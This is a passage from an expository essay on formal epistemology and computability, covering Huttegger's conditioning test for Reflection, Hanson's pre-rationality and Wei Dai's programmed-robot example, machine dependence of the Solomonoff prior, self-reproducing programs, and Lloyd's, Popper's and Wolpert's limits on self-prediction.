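If Reflection is restricted to cases of learning, we need a way to recognize those cases. A person may leave a dimly lit room with new opinions about the colour of the furniture but be unable to state any proposition they learned there. Huttegger asks when conditioning could in principle produce such a change. Let P be the prior and P₁, …, Pₙ the posteriors that might follow. The change fits a conditioning model if there is a larger probability space in which P is the starting point and each Pᵢ results from learning one of n propositions that exclude each other and cover every case. The person may never be able to formulate these propositions.

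Huttegger proves that such a model exists exactly when P is a weighted average of the posteriors, with weights that are not negative and add up to 1:

P(w) = B₁P₁(w) + … + BₙPₙ(w) for every state w.

One half of the proof follows because conditional probabilities, weighted by the probabilities of their conditions, average to the prior. For the other half, Huttegger builds a model by pairing each state w with each label i from 1 to n and giving the pair (w, i) the probability Bᵢ × Pᵢ(w). Summing over the labels gives P(w), as required, and conditioning on label i gives Pᵢ.

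The test excludes the clearest counterexamples to Reflection. Someone certain of taking LSQ has only one possible posterior for flying, 0.99, so the weighted average of their posteriors is also 0.99, far above the tiny probability they have now. The spaghetti case also fails the test because the only possible posterior is 0.1 and the present probability is close to 1.

Samet's two-state agent passes the test, even though (1/2, 1/2) is not a Bayesian prior for it. The equal-weight average of (1/3, 2/3) and (2/3, 1/3) is (1/2, 1/2), so Huttegger's construction applies. The two results are compatible because they concern different links between states and beliefs. In Samet's model the state determines the belief, so the agent always has the belief (1/3, 2/3) in state 1. In Huttegger's larger space the label is only a noisy signal of the state, and either belief can occur in either state. An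 outsider who saw only the agent's possible probabilities, and not the states in which it held them, could take it for a Bayesian.

The difference comes from the weights. In R, they are the probabilities that the prior assigns to the agent's various beliefs. In Huttegger's equation, they can be any numbers that make the equation hold, and the prior need not assign probabilities to future beliefs. The two sets of weights coincide if each posterior assigns probability 1 to being the agent's actual posterior, a condition philosophers call luminosity. This is the same condition as Samet's introspection, and under it Huttegger's equation becomes the averaged form of van Fraassen's principle.

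Huttegger presents the test as necessary for rational learning but does not claim that it is sufficient. Suppose a person is 50% confident of rain, and a hypnotist tosses a coin to decide whether to make them 80% or 20% confident. The average of the two possible results is still 50%, so a conditioning model exists, but the label in it doesn't represent anything the person has learned about the weather. The test can therefore identify some changes of belief that evidence could not justify, but passing it doesn't show that a change is justified.

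The same mathematics gives a test for whether two sets of possible posteriors, belonging to two people or to one person at two times, could have come from a common prior. They could exactly when some distribution is a weighted average of the posteriors in each set. Suppose one person's possible probabilities for rain lie between 0.6 and 0.9, and another's lie between 0.1 and 0.4. No single probability is an average of each set, so the two people cannot share a prior, and an even-odds bet on rain between them will look favourable to both whatever they learn.

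The requirements are weaker when only two actual states of belief are compared, such as a person's credences before and after they forget a dinner. If there are finitely many possible states of the world, both sets of credences can come from one prior by conditioning on different evidence, provided that the prior gives some probability to every state the person considers possible at either time. This holds even if the person is certain of a proposition at one time and certain of its negation at the other. The person may never have consciously held this prior or been able to describe it.

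## Beliefs about where a prior came from

Robin Hanson argues in a blog post, *Rationality Requires Common Priors*, that beliefs about how reliable a prior's source is limit which priors a rational person can keep. A prior might come from genes, upbringing or a programmer, and a reasoner can have beliefs about the reliability of each. To suggest that some ways of acquiring a prior are better than others, Hanson gives the example of someone who learns that a probe randomly altered their prior a few minutes ago. That person would probably want the old prior back.

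### Hanson's pre-agents

*Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes* (Hanson, 2006) explains why standard models cannot represent beliefs about where a prior came from. A standard model has a finite set of states, a prior for each agent, and a description of what each agent knows in each state. An agent's beliefs in a state are its prior conditioned on what it knows there. Each agent's prior is the same in every state, so no event in the model corresponds to an agent having had a different prior. Agents therefore cannot be unsure of anyone's prior, or of whether others know it, which means that all priors are common knowledge in the game-theoretic sense.

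Hanson therefore enlarges the set of states. A pre-state is a pair (w, p), where w is an ordinary state and p = (p₁, …, pₙ) lists the priors that the n agents received. A pre-agent is an imagined earlier version of an agent that does not yet know which prior each agent will get. Agent i's pre-prior, qᵢ, is its pre-agent's probability distribution over pre-states. It represents what the agent considers reasonable to believe about the process that produced everyone's priors. It is counterfactual because the real agent always knows its prior. Different agents may have different pre-priors.

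A single requirement, which Hanson calls pre-rationality, connects the two levels. For every ordinary event E,

qᵢ(E | p₁, …, pₙ) = pᵢ(E).

An agent's prior must match what its pre-agent would believe after learning which priors everyone had received. This condition resembles van Fraassen's Reflection principle, except that it applies to the assigned prior instead of a later credence.

The main results follow from the fact that only agent i's own prior appears on the right-hand side. Once the pre-agent knows that prior, the other agents' priors give it no further information about E. If agent i's prior for E had been higher, E must have been more likely by the same amount. Agents must therefore think that their own prior tracks the truth, and that other agents' priors track it only to the extent that they vary with their own.

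In Hanson's example, two astronomers have the same data but disagree about whether the universe is open and infinite or closed and finite. Suppose Ann's prior gives an open universe a probability of 0.8 and Bob's gives it 0.3. Ann would like to say that nature could just as easily have swapped their priors, whatever the size of the universe. Then which prior each of them got would be no evidence about the universe, and her pre-prior would give an open universe the same probability under either assignment. But pre-rationality requires that probability to be 0.8 under the actual assignment and 0.3 under the swapped one.

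If Ann thinks the two assignments were equally likely overall, Bayes' rule requires her to believe that the actual assignment had a probability of 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.3), or about 0.73, if the universe is open, but only 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.7), or about 0.22, if it is closed. Under the same assumption, Bob's pre-prior gives about 0.27 if the universe is open and 0.78 if it is closed. Each astronomer has to believe that the process that assigned the priors favoured their own, so because they disagree about the universe, they must also disagree about where their priors came from.

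Ordinary beliefs about heredity do not justify different priors. If there were a gene for optimism, siblings would inherit it at random under Mendel's rules. A child would be no more likely to inherit it in a world where optimism was appropriate, and neither sibling's variant would be a better guide to the truth. Someone who accepts this and still lets their prior depend on their own variant violates pre-rationality. Hanson makes the same point about children who copy the adults around them. If some children extract more information from their culture than others, the model should treat this as a difference in information, not in priors. A prior that reflects the average attitude of the species may be acceptable, but it would be the same for everyone.

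Beliefs about where a prior came from matter for whether honest people can disagree. Bayesians with a common prior cannot "foresee to disagree", as Hanson puts it. If one tells another, "I expect your next estimate to be higher than mine", the other takes this into account, and the first can no longer expect the gap to remain. In experiments and in ordinary life, people often expect such gaps to last. They could defend themselves by citing different priors, but Hanson's argument is meant to rule out that defence.

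Hanson's argument relies heavily on the pre-rationality condition, which requires a person to defer to their prior before receiving it. This makes sense if the process that assigns the prior is reliable, just as deferring to one's future credences makes sense if no drug will distort them. Hanson concludes that a person whose prior came from an unreliable process should give it up. But someone who accepts that their prior came from a random process could keep it and reject the condition instead.

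### The programmed robot

Wei Dai gives a worked example of the idea in Hanson's paper in *Reunderstanding Robin Hanson's Pre-Rationality*. A programmer is building a robot that must predict a coin toss, A, and tosses another coin, B, to choose the robot's prior. If B lands heads, the robot gets an optimistic prior, which gives heads on A a probability of 2/3, and if B lands tails, it gets a pessimistic prior, which gives 1/3. These probabilities come from Demski's retelling in *Confusions Concerning Pre-Rationality*; Wei Dai uses 0.6 and 0.4. The robot wakes up with the optimistic prior and learns how that prior was chosen.

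Pre-rationality requires a pre-prior that gives heads on A a probability of 2/3 if the robot gets the optimistic prior and 1/3 if it gets the pessimistic one. If B is fair, the joint probabilities have to be these:

| | A lands heads | A lands tails |
|---|---|---|
| B lands heads (optimistic prior) | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| B lands tails (pessimistic prior) | 1/6 | 1/3 |

The two coins match with probability 2/3, so the robot has to treat the programmer's toss as evidence about the later one. But the programmer insists that the tosses are independent. If the robot believes this, heads on A must be equally likely in both rows, and no pre-prior of that kind can satisfy the condition.

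In the discussion below the post, Hanson suggests what he considers the obvious remedy, which is that someone whose pre-prior is reasonable but conflicts with their prior should change the prior to whatever the condition prescribes. Wei Dai replies that this would not change the robot's prior. The optimistic robot's natural pre-prior gives heads on A a probability of 2/3 however B lands, so conditioning on the optimistic prior still gives 2/3, which the robot already believes. The condition fails only for the pessimistic robot that the programmer could have built instead.

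Another participant objects that the condition can count against a sensible reasoner. In the example, Rational Riana wins an AI construction kit in a lottery and builds an AI that gives every lottery ticket a 1/1000 chance of winning. Had Superstitious Sally won the kit instead, her AI would have given her next ticket a 1/10 chance. Riana's AI knows this and thinks Sally's AI would have been wrong. Hanson accepts that a reasoner who believes "if a crazy person had programmed me, I'd have crazy beliefs" is not pre-rational by his definition. He adds that he mainly wants to show that sane people who all believe each other to be sane cannot justify a known disagreement by appealing to different priors. This claim does not cover every rational agent, and Riana's AI seems a good reason not to extend it that far.

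In a second post, *Reflections on Pre-Rationality*, Wei Dai observes that a rational creator would have given us pre-rational priors, but that evolution was not a rational creator. He also asks why the condition should apply only to beliefs. If people should reason as though they had learned their prior as a piece of information, perhaps they should treat their values the same way, in which case everyone should have much the same values. Hanson replies that beliefs are about the world, so they shouldn't change when only the believer changes, whereas values are about the believer. He also sees little connection between pre-rationality and having had a rational creator. In his view, the point of pre-rationality is to use the information contained in how one was created.

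Hanson's paper has a version of the condition that makes this more precise. Let B* be the background information on which an agent bases its beliefs about the origins of priors. The condition becomes

qᵢ(E | p₁, …, pₙ, B*) = pᵢ(E | B*).

For the robot, B* is the fact that the programmer used an unrelated coin to choose its prior. Given B*, the left-hand side is the same for both priors, so the optimistic and pessimistic robots must give heads on A the same probability once they learn how they got their priors. A robot that starts at 2/3 can satisfy this if its prior already treats learning about its origins as a reason to change that probability. Wei Dai's robot doesn't treat it as a reason, so it stays at 2/3.

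The condition does not determine where the two robots should meet. They would satisfy it if both moved to 1/2, or if both moved to 2/3. Wei Dai favours 1/2 by symmetry. Each robot can infer that if it moved to 1/2, its counterpart would too, which is true of no other value.

Moving to the average can also be defended on grounds of accuracy. In the discussion of Demski's essay, a sceptic imagines that everyone sets their initial probability for a proposition by rolling a die and dividing by ten, and asks why anyone should switch to the average, 0.35. The reply is that switching removes the random variation and leaves the bias unchanged. It lowers the expected squared error by the variance of these probabilities, about 0.03, whether the proposition is true or false, but 0.35 may still be a bad estimate.

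### What a pre-prior can do for an agent without one

Demski shares Hanson's intuition that something is wrong with the robot even though it breaks no law of probability, but he doubts that a condition on pre-priors can explain the problem. A pre-prior is a structure that a theorist adds to an agent's beliefs, and the agent never uses it to make decisions. It is unclear why an agent with no pre-prior should care that one built for it fails to match its prior. The pre-prior becomes more relevant if we read it as the agent's own beliefs about what would have happened if it had received a different prior, but then the theory also needs an account of such counterfactual beliefs.

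Demski would therefore like to state the requirement within the agent's own prior, and wonders what would happen if agents did not have to know their priors. Discouragingly, the optimistic robot would still have to be certain of its prior. Let a be the probability it gives to having the optimistic prior. Under the condition, its probability for heads on A is a × 2/3 + (1 − a) × 1/3. This must equal the robot's actual probability, 2/3, so a must be 1. The probability of heads given that it has the other prior is then 0/0, which is undefined.

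In general, the condition makes an agent's prior an average of all the priors it thinks it might have, much like the invariant priors that Samet studied. An agent whose prior is in the middle of the range can meet the condition while unsure which prior it has. For example, a robot whose prior gives heads 1/2 may suspect that its prior gives heads 1/3 or 2/3, if it considers these equally likely. An agent whose prior is at either end of the range must be certain which prior it has, even though the origins of extreme priors most need examining.

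A more hopeful case is a robot whose memory is sometimes corrupted by cosmic rays, where each hit writes a new "prior" into the robot. Its designers can give it beliefs that lead it to distrust and repair the contents of a memory cell when it has evidence that the cell was hit, as long as the damage is not too great. Demski sees this as an update towards pre-rationality, with the news of the hit in the role of B*. It works because the designers anticipated this kind of damage, but Demski has no general account of which priors would respond properly to news about their own origins.

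Hanson comments that an algorithm for becoming fully rational from any starting point is too much to ask for, and that we progress by collecting constraints one at a time. The reply in the same discussion is that Wei Dai's robot is already a perfect Bayesian, so it isn't an arbitrary starting point. Game theory has a similar gap, since the definition of a Nash equilibrium doesn't specify how players would reach one. That gap hasn't made the concept useless, but a constraint that no reasoner could come to satisfy would be a poor standard of rationality.

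### The Solomonoff prior and its reference machine

Pre-rationality requires a prior to fit the facts about its origins, which a reasoner may not know. Another approach is to look for a prior so general that its origins no longer matter. *Solomonoff induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) describes the usual Bayesian view that no such prior exists, because every prior expresses assumptions that suit some circumstances and not others. Ray Solomonoff's 1964 work seemed to offer an exception.

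Solomonoff's method predicts a sequence of 0s and 1s, which can encode any other data. It relies on a universal machine, an idealized computer that can run any program. *All Kolmogorov complexity functions are optimal, but are some more optimal?* (2025) gives Solomonoff's definition: U is universal if for every machine V there is a string v such that U, given v followed by any input x, does exactly what V does with x. In effect, v is an interpreter for V, written in U's language. The Solomonoff prior gives a finite string b the value

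λ_U(b) = the sum of 2^(−ℓ(r)) over all minimal programs r that make U's output begin with b.

Here ℓ(r) is the length of r in bits, and "minimal" means that no shorter initial part of r would do. This is roughly the chance that U's output begins with b if coin tosses supply its input. A program of 20 bits contributes about one in a million, and each extra bit halves the contribution. (The values for b0 and b1 can add up to less than the value for b, because some programs print b and then nothing more. Rescaling can fix this.)

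*A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth, 2022) considers what the prior predicts after a run of zeros. In the programming language Python, a program that prints zeros forever is shorter than one that prints ten zeros and then ones, so after ten zeros another zero seems more likely. But this depends on which operations the language treats as basic. On what Neth calls a "gruesome" machine, the second program is shorter, so a 1 seems more likely. Neth compares this to Nelson Goodman's puzzle about emeralds. All emeralds observed so far are green, but they are also "grue", meaning either green and already observed, or blue and not yet observed. Simplicity favours "green" only in a language that has a short word for it.

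In *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, Müller gives an example of how much the choice of universal machine can change a probability. The example uses machines that print a finite string and halt, and a string s produced by a million coin tosses. A natural machine, U_nice, almost certainly has no short program for s, so it gives s a probability of around 2^(−1,000,000). A second machine, U_bad, prints s on the input 0 and, on any input that begins with 1, does what U_nice would do with the rest. U_bad is universal because it can emulate U_nice, but it gives s a probability of more than 1/2.

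### A random walk among machines

One way to avoid choosing a machine is to average over all of them:

P(s) = the sum over all universal U of μ(U) × P_U(s).

Here P_U(s) is the probability of s on the machine U, and μ is a meta-prior that gives each machine a weight. The weights can be just as arbitrary as the choice of a machine. In *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction*, Young (2026) proves that the weighted average is another Solomonoff prior when a program can approximate the weights from below. A single machine can use the first part of its input to select another machine at random, with the given weights, and then emulate it. The selecting machine is also universal.

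Müller proposed deriving the weights from the machines themselves. U_bad can emulate U_nice after reading one extra bit, but U_nice needs about a million bits to emulate U_bad, since it has to be given s. Unnatural machines seem to be hard to emulate. Müller turns this into a random walk. After reading one bit, a machine behaves like a machine, possibly a different one, that has yet to read the rest of the input. If both bits lead to a universal machine, the walk follows either with equal probability, and if only one does, it follows that one. The walk always moves from U_bad to U_nice, but moving from U_nice to U_bad requires a very long sequence of particular bits.

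If the walk settled down, the long-run share of time it spent at each machine would be a natural meta-prior, independent of the starting point. This distribution would satisfy

μ(U) = the sum over all universal V of μ(V) × P_V(U),

where P_V(U) is the probability of stepping from V to U. Like Samet's invariant priors, it would be a stationary distribution of a Markov process, but with infinitely many machines there is no guarantee that one exists.

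Müller proves that this walk has none. He fixes a universal machine U and builds a machine M₁ that divides its input into blocks of 1 bit, 2 bits, 3 bits and so on. At the first block that is all zeros, M₁ passes the remaining input to U. If no block is all zeros, it prints one 1 for each complete block. Let Mᵢ be the machine M₁ becomes after reading i − 1 blocks, none of them all zeros. These machines are all different, since with no further input Mᵢ prints i − 1 ones. They are all universal, because an all-zero block still makes them pass the remaining input to U.

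From Mᵢ, the next i bits are all zeros with probability 2^(−i), and otherwise the walk arrives at Mᵢ₊₁. The chance that it never escapes to U is

(1 − 1/2) × (1 − 1/4) × (1 − 1/8) × … ≈ 0.289.

A walk that starts at M₁ therefore has a probability of at least 0.289 of never returning. Because every universal machine can reach every other, this rules out a stationary distribution, and the long-run probability of every machine is zero. Müller compares the sequence to a computer virus, since each machine mostly emulates a slightly modified copy of itself.

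A smaller set of machines can avoid the problem. Müller picks a short string u as a reset word and modifies every machine to restart as a chosen universal machine U whenever u occurs in its input. If u has two bits, the walk has at least a 1/4 chance of a reset in any two steps, so it cannot drift away forever. A stationary distribution then exists, and it gives the modified version of U a probability of at least 1/4. But this distribution depends on the choice of u and U, and U plays much the same role as the reference machine that the method was supposed to eliminate.

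Müller shows that no other choice of set would be uniquely natural. A computable rule can permute the finite strings, for example by swapping s with the string 0. Applying this rule to the output of every machine in the set gives a new set whose walk has the same transition probabilities. If the first set has a stationary distribution, so does the second, but with the probabilities of s and 0 swapped. If a set contains all the permuted versions of its machines, as the set of all universal machines does, then permuting the outputs cannot change any probability. If the full set had a stationary distribution, infinitely many strings would therefore have the same probability, which would have to be zero. This gives a second proof that the full set has no stationary distribution.

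These permutations correspond to different ways of describing the same things. Someone encoding the state of a gas in a string can write the particles' positions before or after their velocities, and a computable permutation connects the two encodings. Müller concludes that this ambiguity must defeat every attempt to remove machine dependence. His theorems cover only his own construction, but the wider conclusion is plausible for any method that treats all encodings alike. A method that favours some encodings would need a prior assumption to justify doing so.

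### How much a constant factor settles

Defenders of the Solomonoff prior often reply that the choice of machine hardly matters. If U can emulate V by means of a string of k bits, every program for V becomes a program for U that is k bits longer, so

λ_U(x) ≥ 2^(−k) × λ_V(x) for every string x.

Suppose a predictor loses −log₂ p bits whenever it gives probability p to what actually happens. The inequality then means that, over a sequence of any length, U's total loss exceeds V's by at most k bits. If k is 1,000 and the sequence has a billion bits, the average excess is at most a millionth of a bit per prediction. Sterkenburg proves the same kind of bound for any weighted mixture of predictors, and the bound depends only on the weight the mixture gives to the predictor it is compared with.

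Neth explains that Solomonoff priors based on different universal machines give probability zero to the same events. By a theorem of Blackwell and Dubins, the predictions of any two such priors therefore almost surely converge as data accumulate. This long-run agreement is often enough for theorists. *Realism about the external world* (2026) describes a theory whose only predictions are those that hold for every universal machine. One such prediction is that as a run of 1s gets longer, the probability that the next digit is also 1 approaches certainty.

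The bound is much less helpful for someone with a fixed amount of data. Suppose a machine prints ten thousand zeros followed by endless ones if its input begins with 0. If the input begins with 1 and then a particular 999-bit password, the machine emulates a natural machine, and on all other inputs it prints nothing. This machine is universal, and its constant relative to the natural machine is 1,000. But after ten thousand zeros, the prior it defines gives another zero a probability of at most 2^(−999). For any amount of data, one can build a universal machine whose prior gives the true next bit a probability this small. The constant is finite for each pair of machines but has no upper limit across all pairs, and Young notes that a poor enough choice of machine makes the error bounds arbitrarily large.

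Even reasonable machines can give the same hypothesis weights that differ by a huge factor. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026) considers a predictor trained on data from one machine's prior and tested on data from another's. If the two machines' measures of complexity never differ by more than c bits, the weights they give to the same hypothesis differ by a factor of at most 4^c. The guarantee still holds when the machine changes, but for c = 50 the factor could be as large as 10³⁰.

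*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) proposes that everyone agree on one machine as a "Schelling point", an option people can coordinate on because it stands out. They could still write programs in any language and translate them with an interpreter. A shared machine would end the disagreements, and a simple one would keep the constants small. But agreeing on a prior is no evidence that it is accurate. If people had agreed on a gruesome machine, their pre-agents could object to it as much as the robot could object to the programmer's coin.

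No program can compute the Solomonoff prior, so a bounded reasoner has to use an approximation. By a diagonal argument, every computable prior gives probability zero to some computable sequence. Neth points out that two approximations may rule out different sequences, in which case the convergence theorem no longer applies. Nielsen and Stewart show that one of the two priors must then give positive probability to the pair moving towards complete disagreement as they are updated on the same data. A reasoner that can only use computable priors therefore cannot count on long-run agreement, which was the main reason not to worry about the choice of machine.

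## What a complete self-description can and cannot do

A prior that a bounded reasoner can use is a finite program, and so are the rules that update it, so the reasoner could store a copy of both. A program can contain a full description of itself without an infinite regress, in which the copy would have to include the memory that holds it, which would include a smaller copy, and so on. It is much harder for the program to predict what it will do next than to contain this description.

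### A program that prints itself

A program cannot print its own text just by putting all of that text in quotation marks after a print command. The program also contains the command and the quotation marks, so it is longer than the text it quotes. Adding these to the quotation makes the program longer again.

The solution is to quote a template of the program and use it twice. In the programming language Python, this line prints itself exactly:

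```
a = 'a = %r; print(a %% a)'; print(a % a)
```

The first command stores the quoted text as `a`. This text is a template for the whole line, with a gap, `%r`, in place of the quotation. The second command fills the gap with the template itself, in quotation marks, and prints the result. (Python also turns the `%%` in the template into a single `%`.) The output is `a = `, then the quoted template, then `; print(a % a)`, which is the original line. The regress never starts because the template has a gap where its own copy would go, and the second command fills that gap. The diagonal lemma uses the same method on formulas.

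Once a program can assemble its own text, it can do more than print it. This one prints 51, the number of characters it contains:

```
a = 'a = %r; print(len(a %% a))'; print(len(a % a))
```

Stephen Kleene's 1938 recursion theorem covers every such case. It shows that any computation a program can perform on another program's description, some program can perform on its own. Formally, for any computable function g(x, y), there is a program n that outputs g(x, n) when given any input x. This program assembles its own text and then applies g to x and that text.

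### Changing the interpreter from inside

A program's behavior also depends on its interpreter, the program that reads its instructions and carries them out. Brian Cantwell Smith's 3-Lisp, the subject of his 1982 MIT thesis, gave running programs access to their interpreter as well. It is a version of Lisp, a language whose programs are nested lists and in which one can write a Lisp interpreter quite briefly. A 3-Lisp program behaves as if a second 3-Lisp program were interpreting it, a third were interpreting the second, and so on without end. The computer creates each of these interpreters only when a program needs it, since those that no program has touched all behave in the standard way.

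At any point, a 3-Lisp program can call a special kind of procedure that runs one level up, as part of the interpreter. This procedure receives, as ordinary data, the expression the interpreter is working on, the current values of the variables, and a record of what remains to be done. It can inspect and change this data and let the program continue. Computer scientists call this ability computational reflection. Changing the data affects what the program does next, whereas the Python program could alter its copy of its own text without affecting its behaviour.

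Later languages in this family let a program replace parts of the interpreter that runs it. *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* (Amin, 2026) describes Mitchell Wand's result that, in one such setting, two programs are always interchangeable only if they differ in nothing but the names of their variables. Other code can inspect a program and react to any other difference, so simplifying a program becomes risky. As a result, most of the field turned to more limited tools.

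Amin proposes to keep the freedom but require a proof for each change. A person, a search procedure or a language model may propose a change, and a small proof checker decides whether to admit it. In Amin's demonstration, the proof must show that the new interpreter is a conservative extension of the old one, which roughly means that whatever already worked still gives the same result. The checker admits a change that lets a number act as an instruction to multiply, because (2 3 4) now gives 24 while (+ 1 2) still gives 3. It refuses a change that would double every numerical result. The admission rule is itself data that the system can modify, but only with a proof that satisfies the rule one level up.

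This protects old behaviour but does not show that the new behaviour is useful. The scheme also relies on the proof checker being correct, and it would be circular to establish that with proofs the checker itself accepts.

### The contrary program

A program with a complete description of itself and its interpreter may still be unable to predict its own output. Suppose P is a predictor that takes the text of any program and returns 0 or 1 as its prediction of that program's output. By the recursion theorem, there is a program C that assembles its own text, runs P on it, and outputs the digit that P did not return. P can avoid being wrong about C only by never returning an answer. This holds even though both programs are deterministic and P may have the full text of each.

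Without time limits, this is a form of Turing's proof that no program can decide whether every program halts. But real decisions have deadlines, so *A Turing test for free will* (Lloyd, 2013) adapts a theorem of Hartmanis and Stearns to programs limited to a fixed number of steps. If a program has not answered by then, its output counts as 0. Every program's decision can then be computed by running the program for the allotted steps.

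Suppose the limit is a million steps, and C needs a thousand to assemble its text and reverse the answer. If P always answers within 999,000 steps, C finishes in time and P is wrong. A slower predictor can be right. It runs C for a million steps, during which C is still waiting for the predictor's answer. C reaches the limit without producing an output, which counts as 0, and the predictor correctly outputs 0. Lloyd concludes that any general method for predicting decisions must sometimes take longer than the decisions themselves.

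The theorem is about methods that work for every program, so it does not rule out shortcuts for particular ones. The same limit applies to Lloyd's remark that one cannot take a short cut through a decision, and to his conclusion, quoted in *Free agency and determinism* (2021), that a decider cannot generally know her decision without a process at least as involved as making it. Anyone can see at a glance what a program will output if it counts to a billion and then prints 1. Many of a reasoner's own decisions may be just as easy to foresee, though Lloyd points out that no method can reliably identify the predictable ones in advance.

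The result also depends on how the program uses the prediction. If the program copies P's answer, any answer P gives is correct. Or suppose that publishing a forecast p of voter turnout causes the actual turnout to be 0.8 − p/2. A forecast of 8/15, or about 53%, then comes true because it is a fixed point of this rule. The contrary program has only two possible outputs and always gives the one P did not predict, so it has no fixed point unless P may randomise.

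### Computing one's own future too late

The recursion theorem implies that, under certain assumptions, a computer can output a complete and correct description of its universe at a given time, including itself. Wolpert (2024), in *Implications of computer science theory for the simulation hypothesis*, considers a universe that evolves by computable rules and contains a general-purpose computer whose memory can grow as needed. Let g(t, w, n) be the state of the entire universe after t steps, if the computer starts in state n and everything else starts in state w. For any fixed t, there is a starting state n for which the computer, given w, eventually outputs g(t, w, n).

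Wolpert also proves that the computer always finishes after time t. Suppose it had finished by then, with only the output in its memory. Its state at time t would then describe both the state of its surroundings and its own state. If the surroundings can be in more than one state, this description has to be longer than a description of the computer alone, so the computer's state would be longer than itself, which is impossible.

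One of Wolpert's examples shows that self-simulation requires little foresight. The computer stores the initial state of its surroundings and then only counts until time t. It records its own state at that moment and afterwards calculates what state its surroundings were in. Wolpert calls this a mild form of cheating. In a version with less waiting, the computer continuously describes successive moments, but it finishes each description only after the moment has passed.

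### Room for a record

Wolpert's computer can extend its memory, but a machine with a fixed memory of n bits has only 2ⁿ possible states. A record that distinguishes all of them needs all n bits, which leaves no room for anything else. A record of only m bits, where m is less than n, can take at most 2ᵐ values, so some different states must share a record. For example, if a 1,000-bit machine keeps a 600-bit record, an average of 2⁴⁰⁰ states share each possible value of the record.

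The exception is a state that can be compressed. The machine could use 500 bits for its work and the other 500 for a copy of them. Anyone who knows this layout can reconstruct the full state from the copy alone, much as the Python program reconstructs its full text from the template. But the machine now has only 2⁵⁰⁰ possible states, and half of its memory holds nothing but the copy. Few states compress much without such an arrangement, because any fixed compression method can shorten fewer than one in 500 strings of a given length by ten bits or more.

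*The Impossibility of Accurate State Self-Measurements* (Breuer, 2022), which dates from 1995, proves a similar limit for physical observers. An observer cannot distinguish all the present states of a system it is part of, whether the system is classical or quantum, deterministic or not. *Quantum Information and Wave function Collapse* (2008) attributes the limit in the classical case to the observer having fewer degrees of freedom than the whole system. Breuer's limit applies to the present state, so it does not prevent an observer from learning the rules the system follows.

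Even a record that fits may soon be out of date. Perlis (2008), in *There's no me in meta*, quotes William James, who compared introspection to "trying to turn up the gas quickly enough to see how the darkness looks". Perlis's own system, active logic, works with a delay, drawing inferences at each step from what it believed one step earlier, including inferences about its own contradictions. It also infers from "the time is t" that the time is t + 1, so each belief about the present leads to its own replacement. Perlis does not count this as full self-reference, which would need something like a process that notices it is taking too long, counts the noticing as part of the delay, and stops.

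### Popper's predictor

Karl Popper argued in 1950 that no predictor inside the physical world can predict all of its own future, even if classical physics is true. According to Takács's *One Approach to the Necessary Conditions of Free Will*, Popper's predictor knows every physical law and can carry out every relevant calculation, but is a physical part of the system it predicts. Popper saw both a physical obstacle to self-prediction and a logical one, which he derived from Gödel's first incompleteness theorem.

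Takács illustrates the problem with an example from Richard Holton. At noon, either a red or a blue bulb will light. By 11:59, a superintelligent predictor must press a button if it expects blue and leave it alone if it expects red. A simple circuit detects whether the button was pressed and lights the bulb the predictor did not expect. The predictor is bound to be wrong, even though it knows exactly how the circuit works and has unlimited computing power.

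Philosophers disagree about what causes the failure. Rummens and Cuypers, whose 2010 paper Takács discusses, find three necessary conditions: the predictor is inside the world, its prediction reaches the system, and the system acts against the prediction. Someone outside the world could easily predict the bulb, so they do not consider its colour deeply unpredictable. Takács sides with Victor Gijsbers, who traces the paradox to self-prediction. Once the button controls the bulb, the predictor must predict its own prediction to predict the bulb. The two accounts seem compatible. The predictor can know that the bulb will be the opposite of whatever it announces, but this does not help it choose an announcement.

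Takács reads Popper as concluding that the universe is indeterministic. That follows only if determinism means that a predictor inside the world could foresee everything, which is how Popper defined "scientific" determinism. In the usual sense, where the past and the laws fix the future, the bulb and its circuit are deterministic. The argument works only if the predictor delivers its answer before the event, in a form that can affect it. A single reasoner is in this position whenever its choice depends on its own forecast of that choice. It may still be able to predict other things about itself, for example that it will keep using Bayes' rule.

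### Wolpert's inference devices

Popper's predictor fails as part of a physical process. In *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge*, Wolpert (2017) derives limits without assuming anything about physics or computing power. He starts with the set of all possible histories of the universe. An inference device is a pair of functions on this set. X(u) is the device's setup in history u, including any question it is considering. Y(u) is its conclusion, yes or no, and each answer occurs in at least one history.

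Let Γ be any feature of a history that has at least two possible values, such as the weather at noon. The device infers Γ if, for every value γ, there is a setup x such that

in every history u with X(u) = x, the conclusion Y(u) is yes exactly when Γ(u) = γ.

In the weather example, one setup must guarantee a correct answer to "Will it be cloudy?" and another must do the same for "Will it be clear?" The definition is lenient, because an answer counts even if it is right by accident.

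Wolpert's first theorem is that every device fails to infer some feature. One such feature is the device's own conclusion. To infer whether that conclusion is "no", the device would need a setup in which it concludes "yes" exactly when it concludes "no", which is impossible. Building a second device to infer the missing feature does not solve the problem, because the two together form a larger device that also fails to infer some feature.

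The second theorem concerns two devices that can be set up independently, meaning that every pair of setups, one from each device, occurs in some history. Two such devices cannot both infer each other's conclusions. If they could, Bob's device would have a setup that made his answer match Alice's, and Alice's device would have a setup that made her answer the opposite of Bob's. Some history contains both setups, and in that history the two answers would have to be both the same and different.

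In *Physical limits of inference*, Wolpert (2007) compares these results with the theorem that no program can decide, for every program, whether it halts. But the results hold even in a finite universe, for devices more powerful than any computer, and when the device answers after the event. They require the device's conclusion to be part of the universe's history, and the device to be guaranteed right in every history compatible with its setup.

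For a single reasoner, the first theorem rules out little. The reasoner can correctly answer "Is your answer yes?" with either yes or no. It cannot correctly answer "Is your answer no?", but tomorrow it can report what it answered today. The second theorem may matter more for a reasoner that checks its own work. If two of its parts can be set up independently, they cannot both be infallible about each other's conclusions.

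### Ann, Bob and complete belief models

Adam Brandenburger and H. Jerome Keisler found a limit on models of what two people believe about each other. *The Sources of Unknowability and Self-refutation in Epistemic and Dynamic Epistemic Logic* (2026) gives the sentence that leads to this limit: "Ann believes that Bob assumes that Ann believes that Bob's assumption is wrong." Bob's assumption is his strongest belief, which contains everything he believes about Ann.

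There is no stable answer to whether Ann believes that Bob's assumption is wrong. If she does, then what she thinks he assumes is true, so she should think his assumption is right. If she does not, then what she thinks he assumes is false, so she should think his assumption is wrong.

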